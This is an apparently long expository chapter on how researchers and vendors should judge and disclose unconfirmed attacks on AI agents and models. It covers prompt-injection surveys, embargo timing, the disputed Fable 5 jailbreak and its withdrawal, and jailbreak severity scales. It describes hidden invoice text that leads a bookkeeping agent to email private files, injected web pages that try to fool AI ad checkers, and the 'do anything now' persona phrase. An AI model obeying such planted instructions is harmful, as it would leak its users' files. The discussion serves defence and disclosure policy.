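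Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this argument, because every researcher in the field could make it. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The chance that attackers will discover the method themselves is still relevant to the decision.

### Whether attackers copy published methods

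Publishing an attack does more harm if attackers use it. Some attackers on ordinary software clearly have used published work, since a few of the worms Culp complained about in 2001 contained code that researchers had published. Evidence about agents is newer, and most of it comes from companies that searched the web for planted instructions.

In April 2026, Google's *AI threats in the wild* described a search of Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold 2 to 3 billion web pages. A program searched for popular injection phrases, Google's Gemini model classified the intent of each suspicious passage, and people checked the results. Without this filtering, most hits were articles about prompt injection. Many of the remaining injections were pranks, attempts to win recommendations from AI assistants, or requests that agents stay away.

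Google found a small number of crude attempts to steal data. It did not see a significant number of advanced attacks, such as ones that reused the data-theft prompts researchers had published in 2025. Google inferred that attackers had not yet used this research at scale.

That is the most direct evidence against uptake, but it covers only attacks placed on public web pages. Common Crawl omits most social media, any site behind a login, and private email. An attacker who copied the invoice attack would email it to a bookkeeper, and Google's search could not find it there. The search also relied on familiar phrases, so it could miss an attacker who had reworded a published method.

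Google also reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no counts with that percentage. A rise from 25 pages to 33 would produce the same figure as a rise from 25,000 to 33,000.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gave a more worrying account in March 2026, reporting 22 techniques for hiding or wording injections on live websites. One page, an advertisement for military glasses that Unit 42 judged to be a scam, contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it, and the page's author had labelled the hiding methods in its code. Some attackers borrowed well-known wording, telling the model to adopt a persona that could "do anything now", a formula that jailbreakers had shared publicly for years.

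Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one in the advertisement had fooled a deployed ad checker. It graded severity by the attacker's intent, so a one-line comment telling an AI to delete its database counted as critical. In its classification, 14.2% of the injections aimed to destroy data, while the largest group, 28.6%, only tried to make the model produce irrelevant output.

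*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, 2026), from another security company, Forcepoint, described ten injections and concluded that attackers were actively using the method. It named no agent that had obeyed any of them. It also inferred from wording shared between sites that attackers had organised tools, but the wording would also match if site owners had copied it from each other or from an article on prompt injection. The two companies' samples also overlap, since both include an instruction on the same website to send $5,000 through PayPal.

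Khodayari and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that smaller models complied with injections up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and less often when the input kept the page's structure.

Real people have tried some of the attacks in these reports, which in one sense puts those attacks at the top of the confirmation scale. But they remain unconfirmed in that nobody has shown they succeeded.

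These findings can't show that publication caused any attack. An injection that appears after a paper may come from someone who read it, or from someone who had the same simple idea. Researchers also tend to study popular products, which criminals would target anyway. A search for familiar phrases will find copied wording more easily than original wording, so it may exaggerate how much attackers copy. Google's result may understate copying, because the absence of published prompts from public web pages could mean either that attackers ignore research or that they use it elsewhere.

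A better study would compare similar attacks, some published with working text and some with only a description, and count later attempts at each. A researcher could also put a distinctive harmless phrase in a published demonstration and search for it afterwards. Finding the phrase would be good evidence of copying, though its absence would prove little. Until someone runs such tests, researchers have to guess how much publication will help attackers.

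### A simple model of the decision

Writing the guesses down as numbers makes them easier to challenge. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, D the defenders' gain from early notice, A the attackers' gain from it, and F the cost of a false alarm. Early publication does more good than harm on average when

p(D − A) > (1 − p)F

The left side is the net benefit if the attack is real, weighted by the chance that it is. The right side is the expected cost of being wrong. Rearranging gives the lowest acceptable chance:

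p > F ÷ (D − A + F), provided D is greater than A

If D is 10, A is 4 and F is 3 (invented values), p has to exceed 3 ÷ 9, or one third. If A rises to 7, p has to exceed one half, and if A rises to 9, three quarters. Once A is as large as D, no degree of confirmation justifies early publication, because proving that the attack works also proves that attackers can use it. Researchers would then need to reduce A by leaving out details or by waiting until vendors have limited the damage.

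p depends on exactly what the researcher claims. The road-sign attacks that Wang and colleagues tested failed on most of the commercial cars but worked on one. A claim about a particular product therefore needs more evidence than a claim that some products are exposed. Suppose each of the three bookkeeping products has a 25% chance of being vulnerable to the invoice attack. If the chances were independent, at least one product would be exposed 58% of the time. With the numbers above, a warning about bookkeeping agents in general would pass the one-third test, but a warning naming one product would fail it. The products probably share some defences, which would lower the 58%, and defenders also gain less if only one product is exposed.

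The model's biggest omission is the option to wait for more evidence. Suppose p is 50%. Publishing now is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. If a vendor's test would settle the question, the researcher could wait and publish only if the attack was real, which is worth 0.5 × 6, or 3, minus any benefit lost to the delay. Waiting is better unless the delay removes more than half the benefit of early notice. If p is already 90%, waiting is better only if the delay removes less than about 6% of the benefit. An early test is therefore most useful when the researcher is unsure, and it isn't worth months of delay when the researcher is nearly certain.

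The model also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A large company can switch on an approval step the day it reads the warning, while a small shop may not hear of it until after a theft. The model also doesn't account for publication being permanent. A researcher who waits can still publish next month, so a close result is a reason to wait.

Finally, D, A and F are guesses, and honest people will differ on them. Someone with Bargury's view would set A low, because attackers can invent their own injections, and D high, because customers can change how they use the agent. For a weapons jailbreak, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would set A high enough to outweigh everything else. The formula can't settle that dispute, but it shows which number they would have to argue about.

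### How much to release

Researchers can publish only part of what they know about an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe list outputs ranging from basic insights and detailed results to code and easy-to-use tools, and point out that each helps different people. For an attack on an agent, four forms of publication cover most cases. The numbers in the table are invented, and the last column assumes a 60% chance that the attack is real.

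| Form of release | What readers get | D | A | F | p must exceed | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | The kind of product at risk and how to protect it | 5 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 1.6 |
| Described class | Also how the attack works in general, and which features make a product vulnerable | 8 | 2 | 2 | 25% | 2.8 |
| Redacted demonstration | Also the test results and a recording, without the working text | 10 | 4 | 3 | 33% | 2.4 |
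| Full code | Everything needed to repeat the attack | 11 | 12 | 3 | Never justified | −1.8 |

With these numbers, three of the forms are better than silence, and describing the class is best. A release can therefore pass the test for p and still do less good than a less detailed one. Different numbers would change the order. For instance, if attackers already had the code, publishing it would add little to A.

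Publishing only a warning is safest, but the warning is hard to act on or check. Readers who learn only that bookkeeping agents may leak files can't tell whether their own agent is affected. Describing the class of attack helps engineers know what to look for. It also gives attackers the idea, though they have probably known about prompt injection for years.

The value of redaction depends on how hard the wording was to find. Some attacks rely on odd strings that a program found after thousands of tries, and withholding one saves defenders real trouble. The researcher with the invoice tried six wordings in 30 early trials. Leaving the final sentence out of the paper would delay a competent attacker by perhaps an afternoon. It would still stop people who only copy and paste, and defenders lose little if vendors can get the text privately.

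Redaction also makes a claim harder to check, as when Rein Security didn't name the shopping assistant's owner. The researcher can show the full materials to a coordinator or one independent tester, who then publicly confirms that the results are accurate. This is stronger evidence than a recording, because viewers can't tell whether a recording was staged.

Publishing a defence needs the same care. Grover is a model built in 2019 to write fake news so that others could learn to detect it. Its developers found that articles which had already passed their detector were harder to catch. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason against making the detector freely available. Publishing a filter for doctored invoices likewise lets attackers test their invoices against it, though customers with no other protection may still be better off with it.

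Printing the working text of an injection carries an unusual risk because an AI agent may read the paper. Unit 42 opened its article with a notice advising people not to feed the article to an agent and telling agents to treat the examples as educational. It also showed the planted text in screenshots. An agent may ignore such a notice, so leaving out the working text is safer.

### How long to wait

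In spring 2026, maintainers of open-source software began to doubt that a flaw could stay secret for the usual 90 days, because AI tools were finding flaws so quickly.

Stanley (2026) opened the argument with *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to oss-security, a mailing list for people who maintain and secure open-source software. He coordinates flaw reports for several large projects, which were receiving a flood of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover flaws found this way, and to stop handling them under embargo. His projects already capped embargoes at 90 days, but he added the next day that their processes were "bursting at the seams".

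Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel maintainer, went further in a message that Allard (2026) quoted in the same thread. He wrote that embargoes now work against security because users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. Allard replied that embargoes had always been a very poor idea. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, wrote that Linux kernel developers and the makers of three DNS servers (programs that look up internet addresses) seemed to agree with Stanley.

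Bachmeyer (2026) quotes participants who objected to public reports on practical grounds. One, posting as ROI AI, said that private reports let volunteers work on their own schedule, while public ones put them under pressure and help attackers. Another, Lucas Holt, asked that anyone who goes public at least use their AI to write a possible patch.

In May, the Linux kernel project changed how it handles security bugs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, several researchers at a time were finding the same bugs with automated tools and sending them to a private list, where they could not see each other's reports. Torvalds, who leads the project, wrote that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret". He merged new guidance by Tarreau under which, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel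 Security Bug Guidelines*, developers should handle most security bugs in public because wider review produces better fixes.

Some kernel developers wanted a blanket rule. In the thread about the guidance, *Documentation: security-bugs*, one proposed that any security bug found by AI should be public. Another objected that even if anyone could find a bug, disclosing it immediately would bring it to the attention of many more people. Tarreau accepted the idea of a rule but wanted exceptions, which he didn't yet know how to phrase.

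Some arithmetic shows why the objection is a good one. Suppose other people find a given flaw at random, once every m days on average. The chance that at least one of them finds it during an embargo of t days is 1 − e^(−t/m).

| Average time between finds | 7-day embargo | 30-day embargo | 90-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 4% | 15% | 39% |
| 30 days | 21% | 63% | 95% |

If AI tools cut the average time before someone else finds a flaw from 180 days to 30, someone will almost certainly find it during a 90-day embargo. But most of these finders may be honest. If only one in ten is an attacker, attackers find the flaw once every 300 days on average, and the chance that one finds it within 90 days is about 26%. Publishing on the first day makes it certain that attackers can learn of it. Faster discovery is therefore a strong reason to shorten embargoes but a weaker one to abolish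 them, unless users can protect themselves as soon as they hear of the flaw.

The duplicate reports are good evidence that different people are finding the same flaws. LWN.net's *LLM-driven security reports disrupt coordinated disclosure* also says this is happening independently and within the embargo period. But attackers don't file reports, so duplicates don't show how many attackers have the flaw. The article also describes a poorly coordinated disclosure, of a flaw called Copy Fail, that left vendors, projects and users scrambling.

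A different response is to keep coordinating disclosure but speed up repairs. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who wants governments, vendors and emergency teams to coordinate disclosure nationally and internationally, and to invest in automated repair. That would help with flaws in code. It is less clear what it would do for prompt injection, where the field lacks complete remedies rather than people to write them.

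The kernel's experience applies only partly to agents. Anyone can point an AI tool at the kernel's public code, while a hosted agent's code and filters are usually private. But an attacker doesn't need the code to think of hiding a sentence in an invoice. The general idea of an attack is likely to leak or be rediscovered quickly, but a detail such as the name of a vendor's unprotected tool could stay secret longer. It makes sense to set a short embargo for the idea and a longer one for the details.

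Stanley also warned that operators of AI services may train future models on what users type, which could help the next person find the same flaw. He suggested not using language models to write patches or advisories under embargo. Testing a replica on a hosted model also sends the attack to the model's operator in every trial, so researchers should first check whether the operator keeps the data or trains on it.

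Conference rules can also determine the timing. The security conferences USENIX Security and IEEE S&P and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS set ethics rules for submissions. These can change from year to year, so researchers should read the current call for papers before agreeing on an embargo. Ideally, vendors should have the report by the time the paper goes to reviewers, because review lets more people know about the attack. Posting a preprint on arXiv counts as publication even if few people read it, so the embargo has to cover both the preprint and the talk.

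### Publishing the invoice attack

In the invented case, a sensible embargo would last 45 days from the researcher's first messages to the three makers and the model's developer. That allows two weeks for replies and about a month for the makers to test the invoice and add an approval step. Ninety days would make sense if the makers were building a complete repair, but the approval step is the most useful change here, and they can add it quickly.

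The researcher should tell everyone in advance what would change the publication date. If doctored invoices turn up in real mailboxes, or someone else publishes the attack, the wait should shrink to a few days. A maker that gives a dated plan for a specific change could have another two or three weeks. A maker that only asks for more time shouldn't get an open-ended extension, because publishing would let customers of all three products limit their agents sooner.

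On the agreed day, the researcher could publish a paper that describes the class of attack and reports the results from the replica in full. It would leave out the hidden sentence and the way of hiding it, which vendors and independent testers could request. A short notice for customers might read:

> Text hidden in an invoice can make a bookkeeping agent email a private file to a stranger. This worked in 14 of 20 trials on a test copy, but nobody has tried it on a product. If your agent can read invoices and send files, a person should approve any file going to a new address. You can also ask your supplier whether it has tested this.

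The advice is easy enough to be worth following even if the attack fails on every product, so a false alarm would do little harm. An instruction to switch off all bookkeeping agents would need much better evidence.

The notice shouldn't name the three products while they are untested, because readers would assume they are unsafe. If a maker confirms the attack on its own product, the researcher and the maker should agree on a separate advisory that names the product and lists the changes its customers should make. If another maker tests its product with reworded invoices and the attack fails every time, the researcher should report that too, with the date and the number of trials.

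If a maker never replies, the researcher can still publish the general notice after 45 days, since it names nobody and customers can act on it without the maker's help. The researcher should keep the sentence that triggers the attack private for as long as an invoice containing it could still empty someone's files.

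## Judging someone else's unconfirmed attack

A claim like the invoice one may go to vendor engineers, officials, peer reviewers or journalists. Many of them can't run the attack themselves, and some have to respond within hours. They can still learn a lot by asking five questions in order: what the researcher tested, who has reproduced it, what harm followed, what comparison the researcher made, and who gains if people believe the claim or its denial.

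### Questions for the recipient

A useful account of the test names the product or replica, the version and the date, and separates the steps that ran from those the researcher assumed. The recipient should also ask for the raw logs, because a summary can easily turn "the model described how to send the file" into "the model sent the file".

Reproduction means that someone else ran the attack and got the same result. An expert who finds a report convincing has checked its reasoning but hasn't run the attack. Five news articles based on one press release count as one source.

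"Harm" can mean what an attacker might do, what the test did, or what has happened to real people. If a jailbroken model writes an attack on a flaw that everyone patched years ago, the safeguard has failed, but the attack hasn't harmed anyone and perhaps couldn't.

The right comparison depends on the attack. For a hijacked agent, it is the agent's behavior on the same task without the planted text, and for a jailbreak, it is what the same person could get from another model or an ordinary search.

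Motives come last because they can't show whether an attack works. A security company may be selling a product, and a vendor may be protecting its sales. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers contest the severity of even well-connected testers' findings and decide alone when to update safeguards. Knowing these motives helps a recipient choose which statements to check most carefully, but someone who starts with motives may never get to the evidence.

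### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a disputed jailbreak led to a leading AI model being withdrawn worldwide for more than two weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two models built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

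On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told senior US officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. Axios mentions only the calls, and several independent jailbreaks would be much stronger evidence than several companies sharing a concern about one.

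The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no details.

A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at about 5:20 p.m. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and gave no reason. The rule covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users that night. *How a warning from Amazon led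 the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

#### Anthropic's account

Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, saying the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a possible narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had also reviewed a demonstration, and a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. In the demonstration, Fable identified a few known, minor software flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find them without any bypass.

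Anthropic said that perfect jailbreak resistance was probably impossible for any developer, and that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak for Fable. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process, but argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), she found the technique simple and argued that the model had done what software defenders need it to do. About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that the models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

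Anthropic chose Moussouris as its reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, though Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which she says the company isn't paying her. More importantly, she was judging a report, and neither Kahn nor Axios describes her rerunning Amazon's test. Her review therefore supports Anthropic's reading of the evidence but doesn't reproduce the result.

#### The government's account

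David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the decision. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. Officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government then acted "reluctantly". He added that Anthropic could hardly call the bypass minor, since it had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

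Other officials criticised Anthropic's attitude more than the jailbreak. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

There was a reasonable argument for a brief pause while somebody tested the claim. Officials who hear from a credible company that the safeguards on a powerful hacking model have failed can't wait for a peer-reviewed study. A short pause would have cost Anthropic some sales, while a serious attack could have done irreversible damage. The argument is weaker for a worldwide restriction with no end date, and Anthropic could not address or dispute a threat that the letter didn't describe.

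The 90-minute deadline would look less unreasonable if Anthropic had received Amazon's report some time earlier. Kahn writes that it remains unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic or why Amazon tested the safeguards.

The two sides also compared different things. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced with what other models could produce. The administration seems to have compared the models themselves, since an official told Axios that no other model on the market reached the level of Mythos. This would explain why the administration acted against Fable and not against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, even though, as CNAS notes, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April, within six hours. It is hard to tell whether a universal jailbreak of a weaker model is more dangerous than a narrow jailbreak of a stronger one without testing what each lets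 an attacker do.

Secondhand accounts of a further allegation differ. Nolan says the news site Semafor reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak Amazon found. Tom's Hardware says Semafor reported a suspicion that such a group had accessed Mythos. A group could do either without the other. Nolan also says it was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the subject in their talks about the jailbreak.

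#### The return to service

On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's return and fallout*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair, a newly trained classifier that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, which is more precise than Anthropic's claim.

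Moussouris had written that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was apparently wrong that the technique couldn't be blocked, but Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. The repair may therefore do little to stop a user who only wants the results Amazon got. This fits Anthropic's claim that the finding was minor, but it also suggests that the repair did more to end the dispute than to reduce the risk.

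The later account also corrects an omission. On 12 June, Anthropic described the technique as a way of identifying flaws. On 30 June, it acknowledged that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said all eight other models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The comparison is relevant, but Anthropic ran it itself and didn't publish the number of trials.

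#### What nobody settled independently

The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious Amazon's demonstration was. Moussouris and the signatories of the open letter agreed that other models could do similar work, and none of the officials' statements identifies a result that only Fable could produce.

The evidence is much weaker on what else the technique might have done. A bypass tried on simple, known flaws might also work on difficult, unknown ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but none of these accounts describes an outsider trying it on harder targets, so the word "narrow" partly describes what Amazon chose to test.

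Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of the government's view, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions in July. Testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This direct comparison is better evidence, but FAR.AI tested Fable after the repair, so the result can't show how serious the June jailbreak was.

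Everyone involved had something to gain or lose. Amazon was Anthropic's largest investor, with $13 billion committed, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). It was also a competitor. Anthropic had filed to go public and was fighting the Pentagon in court. Kahn reports that Axios quoted a source who said the administration considered Moussouris a "radical Democrat". Her politics don't affect whether Haiku 4.5 can write the same code, and an official could have asked CAISI to check that in an afternoon.

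### Two scales for jailbreaks

Developers and officials had no agreed way to describe how serious the Fable jailbreak was. CNAS proposed one on 26 June, while the model was still offline. After Fable returned, Anthropic released an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was developing with several partners. Each proposal has four axes, and the two sets overlap a good deal.

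| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Unlocks: how dangerous the material is, and whether people could already get it |
| How widely it works | Breadth: the number of different attack tasks it works on | Universality: one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields |
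| The effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization: the work and skill needed to turn it into an attack | No separate axis |
| Who can get it | Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it |
| The kind of interaction | No separate axis | Depth: a single exchange, a conversation, or a long task by an agent |

Under Anthropic's draft, assessors add the four scores and convert the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Assessors can raise the final level, for example when a developer has no quick way to reduce the danger, but they can't lower it.

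Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. In two imagined cases, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool could, so the jailbreak would be serious. In a third, a present-day model finds the same flaw, but the score is zero because every scanner now detects it and attackers gain nothing from the model's help.

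This rule is sensible for a single old flaw, but it makes the score depend heavily on what the finding is compared with. If officials accepted Anthropic's tests of other models, Amazon's finding would score zero for capability gain and the assessment would end there. The rule could also understate a flaw shared by a whole class of models. If one technique worked on every leading model, each developer could cite the others as proof that attackers gained nothing new.

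Neither scale accounts for how well anyone has confirmed the claim. A jailbreak that one person described on the phone would get the same score as one that three laboratories had reproduced, if the two descriptions matched. CVSS used to adjust for report confidence, and although the weights were too small to help much, the score at least reflected some doubt. An official could avoid the problem by stating the severity and the strength of the evidence together: "This is CJS-3 if the report is accurate. The report is one company's account, and nobody has reproduced the attack."

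Discoverability can also change a score regardless of how strong the evidence is. The draft gives the maximum on this axis to a technique that is public, or so simple that it might as well be, and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. This is reasonable as a measure of danger, since more attackers can use a published technique. But publication also lets others test the claim, so a score that rises on the day of publication may look like confirmation even when nobody has run the attack.

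Both scales suit jailbreaks better than hijacked agents. In the invented invoice case, the attacker gains no knowledge or new skill, because anyone can send an email. Under Anthropic's draft, the capability gain would arguably be zero, even if the email contained the company's payroll. CNAS's depth axis covers agents carrying out long tasks, but "unlocks" again refers to what the model gives the attacker. Neither scale accounts for which files the agent can open or whether a person has to approve the message.

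Later work has kept to the same subject. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released the first version of its own framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, and *Explained* (Kumari) says it measures the severity of attempts to get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Someone assessing the invoice attack would still need a different measure.

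### CNAS's process for the government

CNAS puts confirmation into its proposed procedure instead of its scale. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would meet model developers every month to follow whether attackers or defenders were ahead. They would also set up a standing process for handling jailbreak reports, in which they would:

1. receive each report, then reproduce the attack and variants of it;
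2. test the attack on other companies' models;
3. assess its severity on the four axes;
4. share the findings within the government and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the risk.

The response would then depend on the severity. Officials could ask for a patch or broader changes to the safeguards, restrict the model to users with verified identities, or cut off public access. They could also help protect likely targets.

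Reproducing Amazon's result and testing other models would have answered two of the main questions about Fable before anyone wrote a letter. Testing variants of a technique is especially useful because it shows whether the technique works only in narrow cases or has only been tried in them.

The proposal sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't explain what happens to a model in the meantime. It also gives the government power to authorise disclosure, which could delay a warning that customers need. The NSA gathers intelligence partly by exploiting flaws, so it may sometimes prefer not to disclose them. A fixed embargo, with written reasons for any extension, would reduce that risk.

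### A prototype mistaken for a criminal's tool

Recipients can also misjudge where an attack came from. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. PromptLock used a language model to write parts of its own code as it ran.

ESET said that it had seen no real attacks and that the program looked like a proof of concept, but the phrase "first known AI-powered ransomware" was repeated more widely than that caution. Researchers at New York University then identified the program as their academic prototype. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware and shares samples with security companies, and ESET had found it there. ESET updated its account.

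ESET was right about what the program could do, but many readers wrongly inferred that a criminal had built it. They moved the attack on the confirmation scale from a laboratory test to something attackers were using, although no new test or victim had appeared. The researchers could have prevented the confusion by putting a plain label and a contact address inside the file. A journalist could have asked whether anyone had found a victim.

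### SquareX and Perplexity

In November 2025, SquareX reported a weakness in Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI agent. SquareX said a little-known interface let Comet's own extensions run programs on the user's computer, which browsers normally prevent. The company demonstrated an attack that used the interface to run ransomware.

Perplexity called the report false and described it as fake security research. It said the demonstration worked only if a person turned on developer mode and manually installed the malicious extension. SquareX replied that this was only one way to show the danger, and that an attacker who compromised Perplexity's own extension or website would not need the user's help. SquareX also said Perplexity had quietly disabled the interface after the report came out.

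SquareX and Perplexity were mostly arguing about different steps of the attack. SquareX had good evidence that the interface was powerful, but it had not shown an attacker reaching it on an ordinary user's computer without the user's help. Perplexity's objection to the demonstration was fair, but it didn't show that the interface was safe. The later change suggests that Perplexity thought the access was unnecessary, though companies also remove features as a precaution.

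SquareX sells browser security and Perplexity was promoting a new browser, so their commercial motives give no reason to believe one over the other. A reviewer could write something both companies could probably have agreed to: "The interface exists and can run programs. The demonstrated attack needs the user to install an extension. Nobody has shown that the attack works remotely."

### Floods of false reports

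A recipient needs time to ask such careful questions. In 2025, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, began to run out of it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July that about 20% of the year's security reports looked like low-quality AI output, and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities.

The project had already begun asking reporters whether they had used AI and banning those who sent machine-written nonsense. At the end of January 2026, it stopped paying for reports. Stenberg hoped this would remove the incentive to send reports that nobody had checked.

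When real flaws are rare, most of the reports that pass even a careful first reading are false. Suppose a reviewer keeps 90% of the real reports and wrongly keeps 10% of the false ones. If 15 of every 100 reports are real, about 61% of those the reviewer keeps will be real. If only 5 of every 100 are real, about 32% will be.

Rejecting every report that lacks a working demonstration on the product would have filtered out much of what curl received, because its maintainers can run curl on their own machines. It would also reject the invoice report, whose author had good reasons not to test a live product.

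A vendor can use signs of care that are quicker to check. Machine-written reports often refer to functions or settings that don't exist, which an engineer can check in minutes. A researcher who built a replica can send logs, explain a failed trial, and answer a question about the set-up the same day, which someone who pasted a model's output into a form usually can't do. Stating that the attack has worked only on a replica should count in a report's favour, since someone inventing a report has little reason to admit a limit.

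This filter will eventually stop working, because AI models are getting better at answering questions too. It also doesn't help with a flood of accurate reports, which the Linux kernel's maintainers were facing by spring 2026.

### Correcting the record

A claim that turns out to be wrong or exaggerated can stay for years in databases, papers and news articles, each of which has its own way of recording a correction.

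A record in the CVE catalogue can be tagged "disputed" when one party disagrees that the issue is a vulnerability. The programme that runs the catalogue doesn't decide who is right, and readers have to follow the references to learn what the dispute is about. The programme can also mark a record as rejected, for example if it duplicates another or the issue turns out not to be a vulnerability. Many agent attacks never get a CVE number, so they can't be marked in either way.

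Preprints are easier to change. A server such as arXiv lets researchers post a new version and keeps the old ones for comparison. But saved copies of the first version, and articles that quoted it, won't be updated automatically. Even people who see the new version may never notice that a success rate has fallen from 70% to 20% if the notes mention only "minor revisions". A researcher who corrects a success rate should put the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change at the top of the abstract.

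Published failures to reproduce an attack are the most informative and least common kind of correction. The tests of road-sign attacks on commercial cars were a good example. A report that says only "we could not reproduce this" is nearly useless, because readers can't tell whether the attack is false or the set-up was different. If an attack works 70% of the time, ten independent attempts would all fail by chance only about six times in a million. A team that sees ten such failures should look for differences between its system and the original before accusing anyone of inventing the attack.

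Anyone who publishes a failure to reproduce an attack should first send it to the original researcher, as Lu's group did with the stop-sign stickers, and should release enough detail for a third party to decide between the two results. News outlets should correct their original article as well as publish a new one, since people searching for the attack will still find the original.

### The vendor's reply to the invoice report

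In the invented invoice case, the maker of one bookkeeping product receives the researcher's first message. It has no evidence about its own product yet, but it can answer both of the researcher's questions from its documentation and code. A good reply would be:

> Thank you for your report, which we have filed as case 118. We have not yet tested the attack. Our agent does read hidden text in documents, and until today it could email files to new addresses without asking the user. We have switched on an approval step for every customer. This is a precaution and does not mean the attack works on our product. Please send the invoice, the replica's settings and the logs to the engineer copied here. Within ten days she will run the invoice 50 times with the hidden sentence and 50 times without it, on a private copy of yesterday's version of our product. We will send you both results, even if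 the attack never works. You are free to tell other makers. We suggest publishing 45 days after your first message.

The engineer tests yesterday's version because the new approval step could stop the attack and hide whether customers had been exposed. Separating the precaution from the finding also saves the researcher from guessing, as outsiders had to when Google dealt with the Gemini calendar flaw.

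If the file arrives in 30 of the 50 trials and in none of the clean trials, the maker has reproduced the attack and can start searching its records for customers who received similar invoices. If the file never arrives, the true success rate for that invoice could still be as high as about 7%. The engineer should then let someone who knows the product's filters reword the hidden sentence and try again.

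If a journalist calls before the tests finish, the maker could say: "A researcher has shown this attack on a copy of an agent like ours. We don't yet know whether it worked on our product. Our agent now asks before it sends a file to a new address."
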